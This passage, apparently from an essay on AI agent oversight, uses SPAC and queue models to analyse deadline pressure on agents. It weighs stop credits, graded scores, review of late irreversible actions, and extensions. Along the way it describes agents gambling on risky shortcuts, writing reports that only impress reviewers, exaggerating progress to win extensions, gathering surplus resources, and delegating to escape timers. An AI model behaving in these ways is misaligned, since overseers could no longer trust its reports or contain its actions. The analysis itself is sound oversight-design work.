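The most direct remedy is to give the agent some credit for an orderly stop, as a payment for liquidation did in the SPAC search model. In the queue example, suppose the car scores 1 for reaching the exit, 0 for crashing and s for still being safely in the queue when time runs out. With one place to go and one step left, waiting scores 0.5 + 0.5s on average and overtaking scores 0.8 + 0.1s, so waiting is better only if s is above 0.75. With three places to go and one step left, the car can't reach the exit, so any credit is enough to make waiting better. An agent that is almost finished therefore needs the largest credit to keep it from taking a risk.

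A large credit for stopping can also make agents give up too soon. Suppose honest work on a task has an 80% chance of success at the start but only 20% with an hour left, while a dangerous shortcut has a 50% chance of passing the check at any time. With a credit of 0.6, honest work is still the best choice at the start, and stopping is better than the shortcut in the last hour. But on a harder task, where honest work has only a 40% chance at the start, the same credit makes it best to stop immediately. Paying SPAC sponsors for liquidation can likewise make them give up too soon.

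Developers could reduce this problem by crediting the agent for what it hands over, not for stopping. Anthropic's countdown is meant to leave the model time to summarise its findings and report its progress, and a reviewer could score that report. But the agent might learn to write reports that merely impress the reviewer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in BoMAI, which has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

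### Graded scores

Another option is to give credit for each test passed. Suppose an agent must pass 80 of 100 tests. If it continues carefully, it will pass 70. If it rewrites the program at the last minute, it has an even chance of passing 85 or 45. Under a pass-or-fail score, careful work earns nothing and the rewrite succeeds half the time. If each test is worth one point, careful work earns 70 points and the rewrite earns 65 on average, so the agent has no reason to gamble.

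As with the flow of money into funds, a reward that rises in a straight line neither encourages nor discourages extra risk. If the rewrite had been equally likely to pass 90 tests or 50, its average would have been 70, the same as for careful work. The agent would then have had no preference between the two, even if the rewrite could damage something the tests don't measure.

Graded scores also have a practical drawback. Some work is useless until it is finished, such as a payment system that charges customers but can't record who has paid. An agent that earns points for each part may complete the easy parts and leave the essential one undone. People, at least, do not respond to payoffs alone. The finance professionals also reacted to a ranking that didn't affect their pay. If language models have picked up similar responses from human writing, a graded score won't remove them while the prompt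 still describes the agent as losing.

### Review of late irreversible actions

In the SPAC search model, a reviewer who checked only the last two of the eight offers would see every harmful deal. The evidence from real SPACs is less clear, but mergers that sponsors announced late had worse long-run returns. No comparable evidence shows that AI agents' late actions are worse, so the case for reviewing those actions more closely depends on the theory, the SPAC data and the simulated agents.

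A sensible rule would cover actions near the deadline that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending payments. OpenAI already asks its models to prepare for hard-to-undo actions at any point in a task, for example by making backups, doing a trial run and recording how to reverse what they did. Near the deadline, someone could review these preparations without inspecting every small change.

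The clock should stop while an agent waits for approval. Otherwise, asking uses up time near the deadline, when the agent has the least left and approval is most needed. The rule also gives an agent a reason to act just before the review period begins. Requiring approval for the most serious actions throughout the task would prevent this but would mean more requests. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything.

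The reviewer's own incentives also matter, as the weakness of SPAC shareholders' votes shows. A project manager whose bonus depends on the agent meeting its deadline would be a poor choice of reviewer just before that deadline.

### Extensions

More time lets an agent finish without taking a shortcut, but the new deadline can create the same pressure. In the SPAC search model, a longer search reduced harmful deals only slightly.

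An agent that can expect extensions also has more reason to gather resources, because it has longer to use them. In the earlier example with extra computers, an agent with 40 steps left does better to work on its task straight away. If it expects another 40, it can plan for 80, and gathering the computers first is the better choice. It might also gain by exaggerating its progress to the person who decides on the extension.

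OpenAI's rule addresses part of this problem by requiring a person to confirm a new scope before work continues. Sub-agents must work under the same scope, so an agent can't get around the timer by delegating. The person could also ask for evidence of progress, such as test results, and decide well before the deadline, while the agent can still stop in an orderly way. But refusing a short extension can waste nearly finished work, and someone has to be available to decide.

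Anthropic's system lets Claude slightly overrun its task budget without a human decision. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it. A separate hard limit cuts off any response that gets too long. A soft limit followed by a hard one gives an agent room to leave its work in order, but an agent that learns to rely on that room may treat the hard limit as its real deadline.

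Many extensions would be unnecessary if the original limit were realistic. Anthropic advises customers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget that would cover 99% of those tasks. If future tasks are similar, only about one in a hundred will need more. But the other 99 will have a looser limit than they need, which gives the agent more time for gathering resources that could pay off.
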